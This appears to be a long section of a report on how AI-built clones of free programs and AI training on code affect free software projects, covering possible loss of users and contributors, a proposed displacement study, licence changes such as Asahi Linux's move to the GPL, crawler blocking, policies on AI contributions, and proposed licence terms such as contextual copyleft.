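GIMP, Krita and Inkscape don't appear to have published figures showing a loss of users, contributors or donations since ArtCraft came out in October 2026. They also seem to have made no formal statement about it. No loss is known at LibreOffice or the free video editor Kdenlive either, though ArtCraft's office programs are newer and less developed than its Adobe clones.

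GIMP's releases offer a little indirect evidence about whether contributors leave. In its April notes for version 3.2.4, GIMP (2026) welcomed patches from several new contributors, and in its September notes it thanked new and longtime contributors. So GIMP was still attracting contributors shortly before the clones appeared, years after AI coding tools had become common. The November release shows that work continued, but it came only a month after ArtCraft, so GIMP's developers must have done much of that work before ArtCraft appeared.

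Krita's users may be unusually hard to win over with an AI-made clone. In April its maintainer, Halla Rempt, proposed that the project neither use nor discuss AI for coding until October. In *Moratorium on the use of AI for coding*, Rempt (2026) expected "a furious backlash from our users and supporters" if Krita allowed such tools, because so many artists hate AI. People who would abandon Krita over AI-written code are unlikely to move to ArtCraft, most of which was written by AI agents. This hostility to AI also makes it harder for Krita to use AI to make up for any contributors it loses.

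### How much lost work AI could replace

In a hypothetical case, a free photo editor has 100,000 users, 100 of whom contribute equal amounts of work. A clone then takes 20,000 of the users. The effect on the project depends on whether contributors are more or less likely to leave than other users.

Contributors spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest on work such as reviewing changes, answering questions and preparing releases. AI speeds up only the coding. If coding becomes s times as fast, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4/s of the original time. The project gets exactly as much done as before when the share of contributors who remain equals that fraction.

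| Contributors' chance of leaving, compared with other users | Contributors left | Extra output needed from each | Coding speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 90 | 11% | 1.3 times |
| The same | 80 | 25% | 2 times |
| One and a half times | 70 | 43% | 4 times |
| Twice | 60 | 67% | No speed-up is enough |

In the last row, the remaining 60 contributors need all their time for the work that AI doesn't speed up. The result would improve if AI also helped with reviews or bug reports, or if fewer users meant fewer questions to answer. It would get worse if contributors had to sort through poor AI-written changes. If that took another 5% of the original hours, 80 remaining contributors would need to code about 2.7 times as fast, instead of twice as fast.

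Current agents seem able to double the speed of coding, given how quickly they ported Bun. But some of the gain may not last. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) cites research that linked autonomous agents to more churn, meaning developers soon had to change the new code again. Projects that ban AI code get no speed-up.

The example's least realistic assumption is that contributors are interchangeable. Losing the person who backports fixes would probably hurt GIMP more than losing ten people who each send one patch a year.

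AI can't replace lost donations. If 1% of users each give $20 a year, a drop from 100,000 users to 80,000 cuts a project's income from $20,000 to $16,000, and the project may have to pay for coding agents out of the smaller sum.

### A comparison that could detect displacement

A fall in GIMP's downloads next year wouldn't prove that PhotoCraft had caused it, because people might be asking AI models to edit their pictures instead. A difference-in-differences analysis, which would compare GIMP with similar projects that have no clone, could separate the two explanations. The comparison would also help in a copyright case.

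*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) applies the method to projects that adopted coding agents. Four projects made 151 commits, or recorded changes, in the six months before they adopted an agent called OpenHands and 752 in the five months after. The paper warns against attributing this fivefold rise to the agent, since developers may, for example, adopt one just when they are planning a lot of work.

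A study of displacement could go as follows:

1. Put GIMP, Krita, Inkscape, Kdenlive and LibreOffice in one group, since ArtCraft has a counterpart to each. Put free desktop programs without a close clone in the other, such as QGIS for maps and MuseScore for sheet music.
2. Collect monthly figures from October 2024 on downloads, donations, accepted changes, first-time contributors and how many of them return.
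3. Check that both groups followed similar trends until October 2026. If they didn't, the comparison group is a poor guide to what would have happened without the clones.
4. After at least a year, subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the cloned group.
5. Repeat the calculation with a false starting date, such as October 2025. It should find nothing.

Suppose first-time contributors fall by 15% in the cloned group and by 10% in the other. The clones could then account for about five percentage points, and the other ten would come from AI use in general or something else that affected both groups. With so few projects, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers could test this by repeatedly picking five projects at random from the two groups combined, treating them as the cloned ones, and counting how often the gap is at least as large.

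Totals for the whole group would also be less misleading than figures for single projects, because someone who leaves GIMP for Krita still uses free software. A short survey could ask new ArtCraft users what they used before and what they would use if ArtCraft didn't exist. This would show whether ArtCraft is taking users from GIMP or filling the gap that Salvatrice describes.

October 2026 may be too early a starting date, since few people will switch to a clone that can't do the job. The clones' differences in quality provide another test. If clones displace free programs, the drawing program Inkscape should lose users to VectorCraft before the page-layout program Scribus loses any to the much weaker DesignCraft.

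## How free software projects have responded

Free software projects have acted without waiting for a good study of displacement, which would need at least a year of data. Some have changed their licences or considered hiding part of their work to make it harder to copy. Others have left GitHub, blocked the crawlers that collect training data, or made rules about AI-written contributions.

### Asahi Linux moves to the GPL

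Asahi Linux used to put most of its own code under the MIT licence so that other operating systems could reuse it, especially the BSDs, a family of free Unix-like systems that prefer permissive licences. In November 2026 it announced that it was moving all its repositories to version 2 or later of the GPL.

According to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026), the project switched from the MIT License to the GPL because of several attempts to "hijack our work", replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple computers. The report describes some extreme cases in which people took unfinished code from contributors' personal repositories and either published it without credit or had a language model rewrite it to hide its origin. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes this passage, along with a statement from the news site It's FOSS that it knows of no other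 major project that has adopted copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted copying.

The passage names nobody and includes no code for outsiders to compare. In September, Smith (2026), who writes Tedium, had linked to a news story about a fork of Asahi that uses language models and runs on the M4 Mac mini. *Asahi Linux abandonne MIT et adopte pleinement la licence GPL* notes that the announcement followed the release of Omarchy 4.5, a Linux distribution that relies on Asahi's installer. Neither fact shows who did the copying.

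Asahi also wrote that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this". That is only partly true, because anyone who copies a substantial portion of the code must keep the licence notice. The notice for m1n1, Asahi's bootloader, credits "The Asahi Linux contributors". People who published copied code without that notice broke the MIT licence too.

Asahi's switch to the GPL affects the BSDs most. Asahi had chosen the MIT licence largely for their benefit, and Slashdot reports criticism from BSD developers. OpenBSD's support for Apple's newer computers depends on m1n1, the bootloader that starts the machine and hands control to the operating system. OpenBSD can still start from a GPL bootloader, because the bootloader is separate from its kernel. But if it copied a new Asahi driver into the kernel, it would have to distribute the combination under the GPL. Its developers can keep using the older MIT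 code, but that code will become less useful with each new Apple chip.

Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reports that Asahi's licence change is not yet complete and compares it to Wine's move from the MIT licence to the LGPL in 2002, which also followed worries about closed forks. The company TransGaming kept selling a closed version based on the older Wine code but gave it up in 2011, while Wine is still being developed. This is encouraging for Asahi, although a company today could ask an AI model to rewrite each new version of the free code, which TransGaming could not do.

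### Can the GPL stop a disguised rewrite?

The GPL gives Asahi more rights against some rivals than others:

| What a rival does with an Asahi driver | Under MIT | Under the GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it into a closed product | Allowed, with the notice | Infringes |
| Copies it into a product sold with source code under the GPL | Allowed, with the notice | Allowed |
| Has a model reword it and keeps the result closed | Allowed, with the notice if substantial parts remain | Infringes if protected expression remains |
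| Learns from it how the chip works and writes a new driver | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row describes the practice that prompted the move. Asahi now has a better claim against a rival who disguises the code, but such a rival is trying to avoid being noticed. It's FOSS argues that copying is easier to spot if a product's source has to be public. That helps against people who obey the GPL, but someone willing to hide a driver's origin may not publish its source either.

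The last row may matter even more, because much of Asahi's work is finding out how undocumented hardware behaves. One developer, Sven Peter, spent nearly five years on support for Thunderbolt, a fast connection for external devices, alongside other work. One difficulty was that macOS resets each Thunderbolt controller by changing a few bits in an area that otherwise manages power, and Asahi's developers took some time to realise that these changes weren't just noise. Now that they have published this finding, anyone can use it in a new driver, because copyright doesn't protect facts about hardware. Asahi Linux relies on the same principle when it lets contributors consult Apple's published code to learn how things work.

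Asahi Linux says in its policy on AI contributions that projects like it can't afford copyright lawsuits in US courts. That statement is about being sued, but Asahi may also struggle to enforce the GPL, because suing someone else is expensive too. Hatta expects few maintainers to sue for this reason.

The Linux kernel has used the GPL for more than 30 years, and its developers have similar worries. In March, kernel developer Brauner (2026) asked in *LLM based rewrites* whether the Linux Foundation or the kernel's advisory board was monitoring the use of AI rewrites to change a project's licence. The GPL should therefore help Asahi mostly against companies that want to stay within the law. It probably won't stop AI companies from training on Asahi's code, which was another of the project's complaints.

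### Withheld tests and closed source code

Good tests make it much easier for an AI agent to rebuild a program, so a project might want to keep them private. SQLite, a database whose code is in the public domain, sells access to its most thorough tests, but it started long before AI agents existed.

tldraw is a library for drawing in web pages. In February 2026, after Cloudflare used AI to copy Next.js, an entry on tldraw's GitHub page proposed moving its tests to a private repository, which seemed to follow SQLite's example. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, then explained that the proposal was more of a joke and that moving the tests would slow the developers down. tldraw did not withhold its tests, and it isn't free software either, because companies need a paid licence to use it in their products.

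Withholding tests would hurt volunteers, who use them to check their own changes. It would also protect the project only to a limited extent, since an agent can run the program and record the results. For the `shorten` function, an agent could try 1,000 file names at different widths and have a thorough set of tests within seconds.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its main source code in April 2026 and released a separate version for hobbyists under the MIT licence. The company said it did this for security, because AI makes it easier to find holes in public code. Hiding the code may help a company that runs the program on its own servers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the code and reporting holes. GIMP couldn't easily do the same, because many people own parts of its code and have released them only under the GPL. Closing the source might not hide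 much either, since AI agents have become good at reading compiled programs.

### Leaving GitHub

In June 2022, shortly after GitHub began charging for Copilot, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, called on developers to leave GitHub. It complained that GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, had not explained why they could train Copilot on copyleft code, or why they hadn't used Microsoft's own closed code. It also objected that GitHub is closed software. The Conservancy stopped using GitHub for its own work and said it would accept new member projects only if they planned to leave, but it didn't make existing members move.

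More recent departures from GitHub have had less to do with training. Zig, the language Bun was first written in, moved to the non-profit host Codeberg in November 2025. Zig's lead developer, Andrew Kelley, complained that GitHub's automated testing service was faulty and that GitHub encouraged people to file bug reports with Copilot, although Zig bans AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, began moving its GitHub mirrors to Codeberg in early 2026, mainly because GitHub kept pushing Copilot.

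Projects that leave GitHub lose some convenience and sometimes money. Zig had received many of its donations through GitHub and had to ask donors to switch to another service. The departures have hardly hurt GitHub, which counted about 94 million developers in late 2022 and more than 180 million three years later.

A project that leaves GitHub avoids Copilot's buttons and prompts, but its code can still end up in training data. Anyone may upload a copy of a free program to GitHub, and crawlers also visit other hosts such as Codeberg.

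### Blocking AI crawlers

A code-hosting site can have a page for every file at every point in a project's history. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 recorded changes can have up to ten million such pages. People rarely open the old ones, but a crawler may request all of them, and the server often has to generate each one on request.

| Service | Reported load |
|---|---|
| Read the Docs, which hosts documentation (2024) | One crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, at a cost of more than $5,000 |
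| SourceHut, a code host (2025) | Its founder, Drew DeVault, spent between 20% and 100% of each week dealing with crawlers |
| GNOME, a desktop for Linux (2025) | Only about 3% of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours passed a test meant to stop bots |

Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, which cut its daily download traffic from about 800 gigabytes to 200. GNOME used Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before showing a page. The browser receives a piece of text and must find a number to append to it so that a hash function gives a result starting with several zeros. A hash function turns any input into an unpredictable string of characters, so the browser can only find the number by guessing. If each character has 16 possible values and the first four must be zero, this takes about 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average.

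An ordinary laptop can solve Anubis's puzzle quickly, and the visitor can then read other pages without solving another. A crawler disguised as a new visitor on every request has to solve one each time. But Anubis can shut out people who have turned off JavaScript, and it is slow on old phones. In August 2025 Codeberg reported that some AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a project's bills, at least for a while. It does less to keep code out of training data, because an AI company needs only one copy and can get it from a mirror or an archive.

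### Bans on AI-written contributions

According to LWN, many projects struggled in 2025 with whether to accept AI-generated code. The collection *open source ai contribution policies* links to dozens of their policies. The projects' reasons mostly concern licensing or quality.

| Project | Rule on AI-written contributions | Licensing reason | Quality reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Banned | Copyright concerns | Quality concerns |
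| NetBSD | Banned unless the core team approves | Presumes the code is "tainted" | None given |
| QEMU | Declined | Contributors can't vouch for their right to submit it | None given |
| Asahi Linux | Banned, with one warning | Models may repeat protected code, including Apple's | Models make confident mistakes |
| Linux kernel | Accepted, with disclosure | The person submitting it checks the licence | That person reviews the code |
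| Fedora | Accepted; contributors should disclose significant use | The contributor takes responsibility | The contributor takes responsibility |
| LLVM | Accepted, with substantial use labelled | The contributor must have the right to submit it | Protects reviewers' time |

Gentoo's council adopted its ban in 2024. The rule, quoted in a mailing-list post by zyxhere (2025), also mentions ethical concerns and allows the council to reconsider if someone makes a case for a tool that avoids all these problems.

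QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, bases its 2025 rule on AI-generated contributions on licensing alone. Its contributors sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that many projects use. They certify, for example, that they wrote a change at least in part and "have the right to submit it under the open source license". QEMU's developers decided that no contributor could safely promise this about a model's output while its legal status was unsettled.

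Asahi also worries about leaked Apple material, which it forbids contributors to use. Its board thinks such material could be in a model's training data, so a contributor who used the model might unknowingly submit part of a leaked document they had never seen. The board also objects to the energy and water that AI uses.

Some projects object to how companies obtained the training data. Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs* describes a small Linux distribution's ban on LLM use, which covers artwork and bug reports as well as code. This objection would remain even if a court ruled the training lawful and the models wrote perfect code.

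AI bans can make contributing harder for people who use AI to write in English. The Hare programming language project bans AI even in bug reports, but it promises in its *LLM usage policy* to read contributions generously and doesn't require good English.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. When nixCraft praised Gentoo's AI ban in a social media post, someone asked what would happen if contributors didn't mention that they had used a model. Maintainers of LibreLane, a free tool for designing chips, sometimes spent an hour reviewing code they couldn't use. Even so, LibreLane's *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* rejects a complete ban as "burdensome and likely unenforceable" and asks contributors to be open about using models instead. A ban can still discourage honest contributors from submitting AI-written code and give maintainers a quick reason to reject obvious cases, but nobody seems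 to have measured how much still gets accepted.

### Projects that accept AI-written code

Unlike QEMU, the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, though both projects use the same certificate. The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from signing it. A person has to review the code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and sign. An "Assisted-by" line records which model was used. Linus Torvalds wanted the documentation to treat AI as "just a tool", and argued that people who send in poor AI-written code wouldn't label it anyway.

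Both policies have merit. A contributor can promise to have read every line, but *LiCoEval* showed that neither the contributor nor the model can reliably identify lines that come from someone else's program. QEMU therefore refuses AI-generated code, while Linux leaves the risk with the contributor. If someone later proved that a particular model had copied code, kernel developers could use the labels to find changes made with it. QEMU would have to rely on contributors having followed its rule.

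Not everyone on the kernel's mailing list accepts this. Ellie (2026), in *Re*, suggested that models should learn only from code that needs no attribution, which would exclude even MIT code because its license requires a notice. Ellie also suggested that the kernel could relicense under the GPL. Ellie wrote about the subject again in June, in *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, after a news report about coding agents in the kernel's firmware collection.

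In February 2026, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian asked about a model trained only on code under compatible free licences. Debian would treat all its output as a GPL-licensed derivative. Debian's *Re* (2026), a reply, expresses doubt that the project has the standing to declare every output a derivative work, since that is a legal question.

The LLVM project, which makes tools for building compilers, was more concerned about the burden on reviewers. LLVM's *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* records that several people wanted a ban and a sizeable group wanted a moderate policy. An early draft of the policy gave maintainers a ready-made reply to "extractive" changes, meaning those that aren't worth the time maintainers spend on them. The final policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and understand the result before asking anyone else to review it.

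The Python library attrs doesn't try to police its contributors' tools, but its *Generative AI / LLM Policy* requires that a person "unequivocally owns the copyright for all changes". In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, someone who had only written prompts could not meet that condition. In its *Contributing / AI Policy*, postmarketOS strongly advises against using language models but mainly asks contributors to understand and test their work and to respect copyright.

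The experience of curl, a free program for transferring data, shows why a project might accept some AI help and refuse the rest. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to produce a long list of possible faults, which led to about 50 fixes. But curl also received so many worthless AI-written reports that in January 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reporting security holes. Rogers had checked his results before sending them, which many of the other people sending reports apparently had not done.

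### What maintainers think about training

Written policies can't show how most maintainers feel about companies training models on their code, and no large survey seems to have asked them specifically about this. In 2024 Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to look after free software, surveyed more than 400 of them about AI-written contributions. Almost two-thirds said they would be less likely to accept a contribution if they knew AI had produced it. They could have been thinking of quality, so the result doesn't show how many object to training. A better survey would ask separately about training, loss of credit and closed-source rewrites, because a maintainer who chose the MIT licence might object only to the loss of credit.

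## Whether new licence terms could restore reciprocity

Maintainers who object to training can do little about it with common licences. The GPL lets a company copy code in-house without conditions, and the MIT licence only requires it to keep a notice. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have therefore proposed new terms. Some would forbid training, while others would allow it if the company gives something back.

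### Licences that forbid training

The simplest proposal is to take an existing licence and add a sentence that forbids anyone to train a model on the work. For academic publishing, *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) suggests a "no train" addition to Creative Commons licences, which authors often use for papers and pictures.

A software licence that bans AI training wouldn't count as free. The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's list of criteria for licences, prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour. As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, licences that meet it, such as MIT and the GPL, therefore can't restrict what people use the software for. The Free Software Foundation also requires that people may run a program for any purpose and study its source code. The freedom to study the code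 arguably covers training, even if the freedom to run the program doesn't because training only uses the code as text.

In a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026), Richard Fontana said that licence bans on AI training would clearly violate the Open Source Definition and might not work anyway. He called licences "very brittle tools".

The rule against such restrictions has practical benefits. A training ban would stop not only a large company but also a volunteer training a small model to find bugs in GIMP. If thousands of projects each banned different uses, anyone who combined their programs would have to check every list. The Free Software Foundation made a related argument in April 2026 against "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance. It said use restrictions can also keep people from using a program for the common good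 (quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*).

A ban would also be hard to enforce. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* points out that authors can't see the original training datasets. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training data, but a summary doesn't list every file.

### Contextual copyleft

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, propose a licence that allows training on a condition. A law journal published the paper in February 2026, according to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes how the Contextual Copyleft AI License (CCAI) would work:

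1. An author releases code under the licence.
2. The licence's special condition applies to a developer who trains a generative model on that code.
3. The developer must then disclose the model's architecture and its training data. Publishing only the weights isn't enough.
4. The duty passes from the code to the model because the licence treats the model as a derivative work.

The third part is aimed at "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open but withholds what people need to check or rebuild it. The licence doesn't try to prevent misuse of the resulting open models. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open models carry more risk than ordinary free software and want regulation to deal with that risk.

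They consider the licence feasible under current copyright law, but Antipov notes that this depends on courts not treating the training as fair use. Whether the licence would add anything to the GPL depends on what courts decide:

- If training needs no permission and the weights contain no protected code, neither licence imposes any duty.
- If training needs permission but the model isn't a derivative work, the GPL still allows training in-house. CCAI could refuse permission to anyone who keeps the model closed.
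- If the model is a derivative work, the GPL already applies when a company publishes the weights. CCAI could also cover a company that keeps them on its own servers.

CCAI would make the most difference in the second case, but that is also where it is hardest to call free. The consultancy inno3, in *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, warns that the proposal may conflict with the Open Source Definition, which doesn't let a licence impose terms on independent works. A model that isn't a derivative work seems to be an independent work. The Free Software Foundation also holds that people must be able to change a program privately without telling anyone. A duty that begins with training, before anyone else uses the model, would be hard to reconcile with its definition of free software.

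Many companies might be unable to comply even if they wanted to. Models trained on code are usually also trained on books and web pages, which a company may have no right to republish. If disclosure means handing over the data itself, only a company with the right to share its whole training set could train on CCAI code.

### A note for models inside free programs

inno3's own proposal is narrower. It covers free programs that include a model, such as a photo editor that uses one to remove backgrounds. The GPL requires source code in the preferred form for making changes, but weights are hard to change without knowing how someone produced them. inno3 compares them to compiled code.

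Its AI Model Component Note states what a distributor should supply with such a program:

- the model's architecture and weights
- the code and settings used for training
- the training data, or enough detail about it to assemble an equivalent set
- instructions for retraining or replacing the model and putting it back into the program

Projects would attach the note to their existing licence as the copyright holders' reading of it. Linus Torvalds added a similar note to Linux, saying that ordinary programs don't fall under the GPL merely because they call the kernel. No court has ruled on his note, but companies have relied on it for some thirty years. A judge could reject inno3's reading, and the licence prevails wherever the new note conflicts with it.

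| | Training ban | Contextual copyleft | AI Model Component Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it demand? | No training on the code | An open model | The means to modify and retrain the model |
| Of whom? | Anyone who trains on the code | Anyone who trains a generative model on it | Anyone who distributes a copyleft program with a model inside |
| Under what right? | Copyright in the code copied for training | The same, or copyright in the model as a derivative work | Copyright in the program |
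| Could authors detect a breach? | Rarely, because training data is usually secret | Rarely, for the same reason | Often, because recipients can see what is missing |
| Would the licence be free? | No | Disputed | Probably, because the licence itself doesn't change |

The note has the firmest legal basis because anyone who distributes a GPL program needs the licence. But it does little for authors who object to training, because it places no duty on a company that trains on GPL code but distributes no GPL program. It also places no duty on anyone whose program calls a model through a public online service.

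### What the FSF and the Conservancy want

The Free Software Foundation has focused on what a model's users should receive. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced a preliminary view that a machine learning application is free only if its software, training data and related scripts all respect the four freedoms. According to slides from a 2025 Foundation talk at FOSDEM, a free software conference, users should also be able to retrain a model from scratch. The Foundation accepts that there can be moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records, but would still call the application nonfree.

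The Free Software Foundation received a notice about the *Bartz* settlement because Anthropic's training data included a biography of Stallman whose copyright the Foundation holds. In March 2026 it asked Anthropic to share the model and everything used to train it, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. Anthropic had little legal reason to agree, because the book's licence already lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment and, according to the news aggregator daily.dev, the Foundation said it lacked the resources for a legal battle.

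The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal coding model. Everything that goes into the model, including the training data, would be under a free licence, and people would use it only to write free software. The Conservancy stressed that this was an aspiration and not a definition. A licence that limited the model's use to writing free software would fail the Open Source Definition for the same reason as a training ban.

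The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, from June 2026, says that the legal status of training is undecided and advises developers to "Copyleft Everything" in the meantime. It also argues that when someone asks an agent to change a copyleft program, the result must stay under the program's licence, whatever courts decide about training. In 2025, Fontana and the Conservancy's Bradley Kühn revived copyleft-next, a new licence. The Conservancy is helping with it and hopes it will suit AI-written code, although no licence can enforce copyleft on code that nobody owns.

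### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must share the model's weights, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to share the data itself.

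Supporters of the Open Source Initiative say developers often can't lawfully share training data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. In *Training data access*, a contributor to the Initiative's forum argued that a stricter rule would leave few useful open models. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, who pointed out that the definition requires more than many supposedly open models provide.

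In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) objects that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. He thinks the Initiative lowered its standard so that existing systems could meet it, and that it should have published recommendations instead of a definition. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Schneier (2024) argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets it stay secret makes no sense. According to Hatta, some Debian developers think that most models meeting the definition would be ineligible for Debian.

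Kühn and Schneier have the better argument about what people need to study and rebuild a model, but the gap is smaller for free software authors. The definition requires a list of the publicly available training data and where to get it, so a public library's author should be able to find out whether a developer used the library. The larger problem for these authors is that the definition is voluntary. A company with a closed model can ignore it and not call the model open source.

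### Contracts and locked doors

The main objection to new licences is that they can't bind someone who doesn't need permission to use the code. Better wording won't fix this, because the problem is the limited scope of the copyright the licence relies on.

A contract might avoid this problem. A project could ask everyone who downloads its code to click a button and promise not to train on it. SAS won its contract claim against World Programming even though its copyright claim failed. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If the first downloader may share the code, as free software requires, a model maker can get it from a mirror without promising anything. The project could prevent this by forbidding people to share the code, but then the code would no longer be free software.

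US copyright law can also override such contracts. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. One reason was that X was using its terms to control copying that it had no right to control under copyright law.

Crawlers can also evade access controls. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* describes RSL, a format that puts licence terms in files and page headers that crawlers read automatically. The terms work only if the crawler obeys them, and it can look for another copy of the code elsewhere.

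Such signals carry more weight in the European Union, where authors can opt out of the data mining exception. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, study how copyleft fits with these rules. An author could reserve the right to mine the code and then offer it back under CCAI. A company covered by the reservation would have to open its model or leave the code out. This is probably the best legal route to contextual copyleft currently, though the author would still have to find out who had used the code.

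### A GPL library changes its licence

Suppose 12 people wrote a library that reads old word-processor files. Version 4 has 40,000 lines and is licensed under GPLv3. They release version 5, with 4,000 new lines, under CCAI. All 12 have to agree to the new licence, unless the others replace the code of anyone who refuses.

An AI laboratory downloaded version 4 a year ago. Version 3 of the GPL grants its permissions for as long as the copyright lasts, and the authors can't withdraw them from someone who keeps to the terms. The change of licence therefore affects only what the laboratory does with version 5:

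| What the laboratory does | If training needs no permission | If training needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using a model trained on version 4 | Allowed | Allowed, because the GPL permitted the training |
| Trains a new model on version 4 | Allowed | Allowed by the GPL |
| Trains a new model on version 5 | Allowed | Must open the model |
| Sends a customer protected code from version 4 | The GPL applies to that code | The GPL applies to that code |

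A laboratory that never downloaded version 4 could still get it from anyone who has a copy. In practice, CCAI would protect only the 4,000 new lines, plus whatever the authors write later.

An AI laboratory would probably leave CCAI-licensed code out of its training data rather than open its model, because one library is worth very little to it. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) notes that licences rarely regulate internal use, so a company that has always trained freely on GPL code would notice the change. But if each CCAI library were worth $1,000 to the laboratory and keeping its model closed were worth $1 billion, a million libraries would have to adopt the licence before opening the model made sense. The first projects to adopt the licence would therefore have almost no influence, though it could have real influence if it became popular.

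Those projects would also face difficulties. The GPL doesn't let people add further restrictions, so a GPL program such as GIMP couldn't include version 5 unless CCAI made an exception. GIMP's developers could stay on version 4 or start a fork. Asahi's move to the GPL created a similar problem for the BSDs.

Detecting a breach would be difficult too. The developers could put an unusual but harmless sequence of numbers in version 5 and test whether new models can complete it. A match would suggest that the laboratory had trained on version 5, but the sequence could also have come from a fork, or from a customer who pasted it into a chat. If no model completed it, that would prove little, because models memorise only some of their training data.

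CCAI also wouldn't prevent another dispute like chardet's, even if it were fully enforceable. Someone could still ask an agent to read version 5 and write a closed replacement, because reading code during a task isn't training. The authors would then have to show that the replacement was a derivative work, as they would under the GPL.

### The Stack and models trained on permissive code

Model makers can also respect authors' wishes without a new licence. For example, developers can look up their GitHub username to see which of their projects are in The Stack, the collection of code BigCode used to train StarCoder, and ask BigCode to leave them out of later versions. BigCode also published tools for searching StarCoder's training data. One quickly checks whether a passage of generated code appears in the data, and another finds the files the passage most resembles, so the user can look up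 those files' authors and licences.

For someone who chose the MIT licence mainly to get credit, a search that traces a model's output to its training data may be more useful than a lawsuit. But the search works only if the model's developer publishes the data or runs the search for others, and it can miss code that the model has reworded. An opt-out from training doesn't change models that already exist. Programmers also have to know about it, and every model developer would need to offer one.

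The Stack leaves out copyleft code by default. This was unusual in early 2023, when *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* found that only one of the popular code models it examined, InCoder, tried to avoid such code. Permissive licences still require notices, though, and most of the datasets Jewitt and colleagues examined lacked them. The second version of The Stack also included files with no detected licence, whose authors may not have given any permission.

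Openly licensed collections of general text now exist as well. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* names Common Corpus and Common Pile, but adds that open-source AI also relies on web-crawl data, which may be impossible to open completely.

A company that leaves GPL code out of its training data respects the authors' objections, but it doesn't give them reciprocity, because it can keep its model closed. An author who mainly wants companies to share their work might prefer that the company train on GPL code and open the model.

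### Paying maintainers

Payment could replace some of the income that projects lose, but a free licence can't require it for training. Some licences for language data do charge certain users. Bot Populi describes the Nwulite Obodo licence for African language datasets, which lets people in developing countries use the data freely but can require others to pay royalties, share infrastructure or offer something else of value. This may be fairer than treating everyone alike, but a software licence with such terms would fail the Open Source Definition, which also forbids discrimination against groups of people.

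A project that owns all its code could use dual licensing instead. It would publish the code under CCAI and sell exceptions to companies that want to keep their models closed. Companies already do this with the GPL, and Fontana criticises the practice because only the owner gets to sell closed licences. Dual licensing would suit a company that owns a popular library much better than it would suit GIMP, whose code has many owners. It also depends on courts deciding that training needs permission, because otherwise companies would have no reason to buy an exception.

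A voluntary fund or a tax on AI companies would avoid these problems, but someone would have to decide how to divide the money. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 a book. The same sum would come to $15 each for 100 million code repositories, or $150,000 each for the 10,000 most widely used projects, enough to pay a full-time maintainer for about a year. Dividing the money by use would do more to keep important projects going, but most of the people whose code trained the models would get nothing.

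Payment may not reduce displacement either, and could even increase it (*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, 2026). With software, this could happen if maintainers used the money to produce better tests and documentation for training, and the models then became better at replacing their programs.

### Reproducible training instead of copyleft

Hatta would replace copyleft with a technical standard. Free software projects already use reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same program, byte for byte. This lets outsiders confirm that a published program really came from its published source. Hatta wants the same for models, and sets out seven requirements:

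1. List every input, including the exact training data.
2. Make training repeatable, or state how much the results may vary.
3. Specify the software tools and hardware.
4. Let independent organisations check the results.
5. If a system modifies itself, log every change.
6. Make sure it can still be checked after those changes.
7. Keep the costs low enough for people to comply.

Hatta wrote these for future systems that improve themselves, and calls the sixth an open research problem. The first four could apply to today's models.

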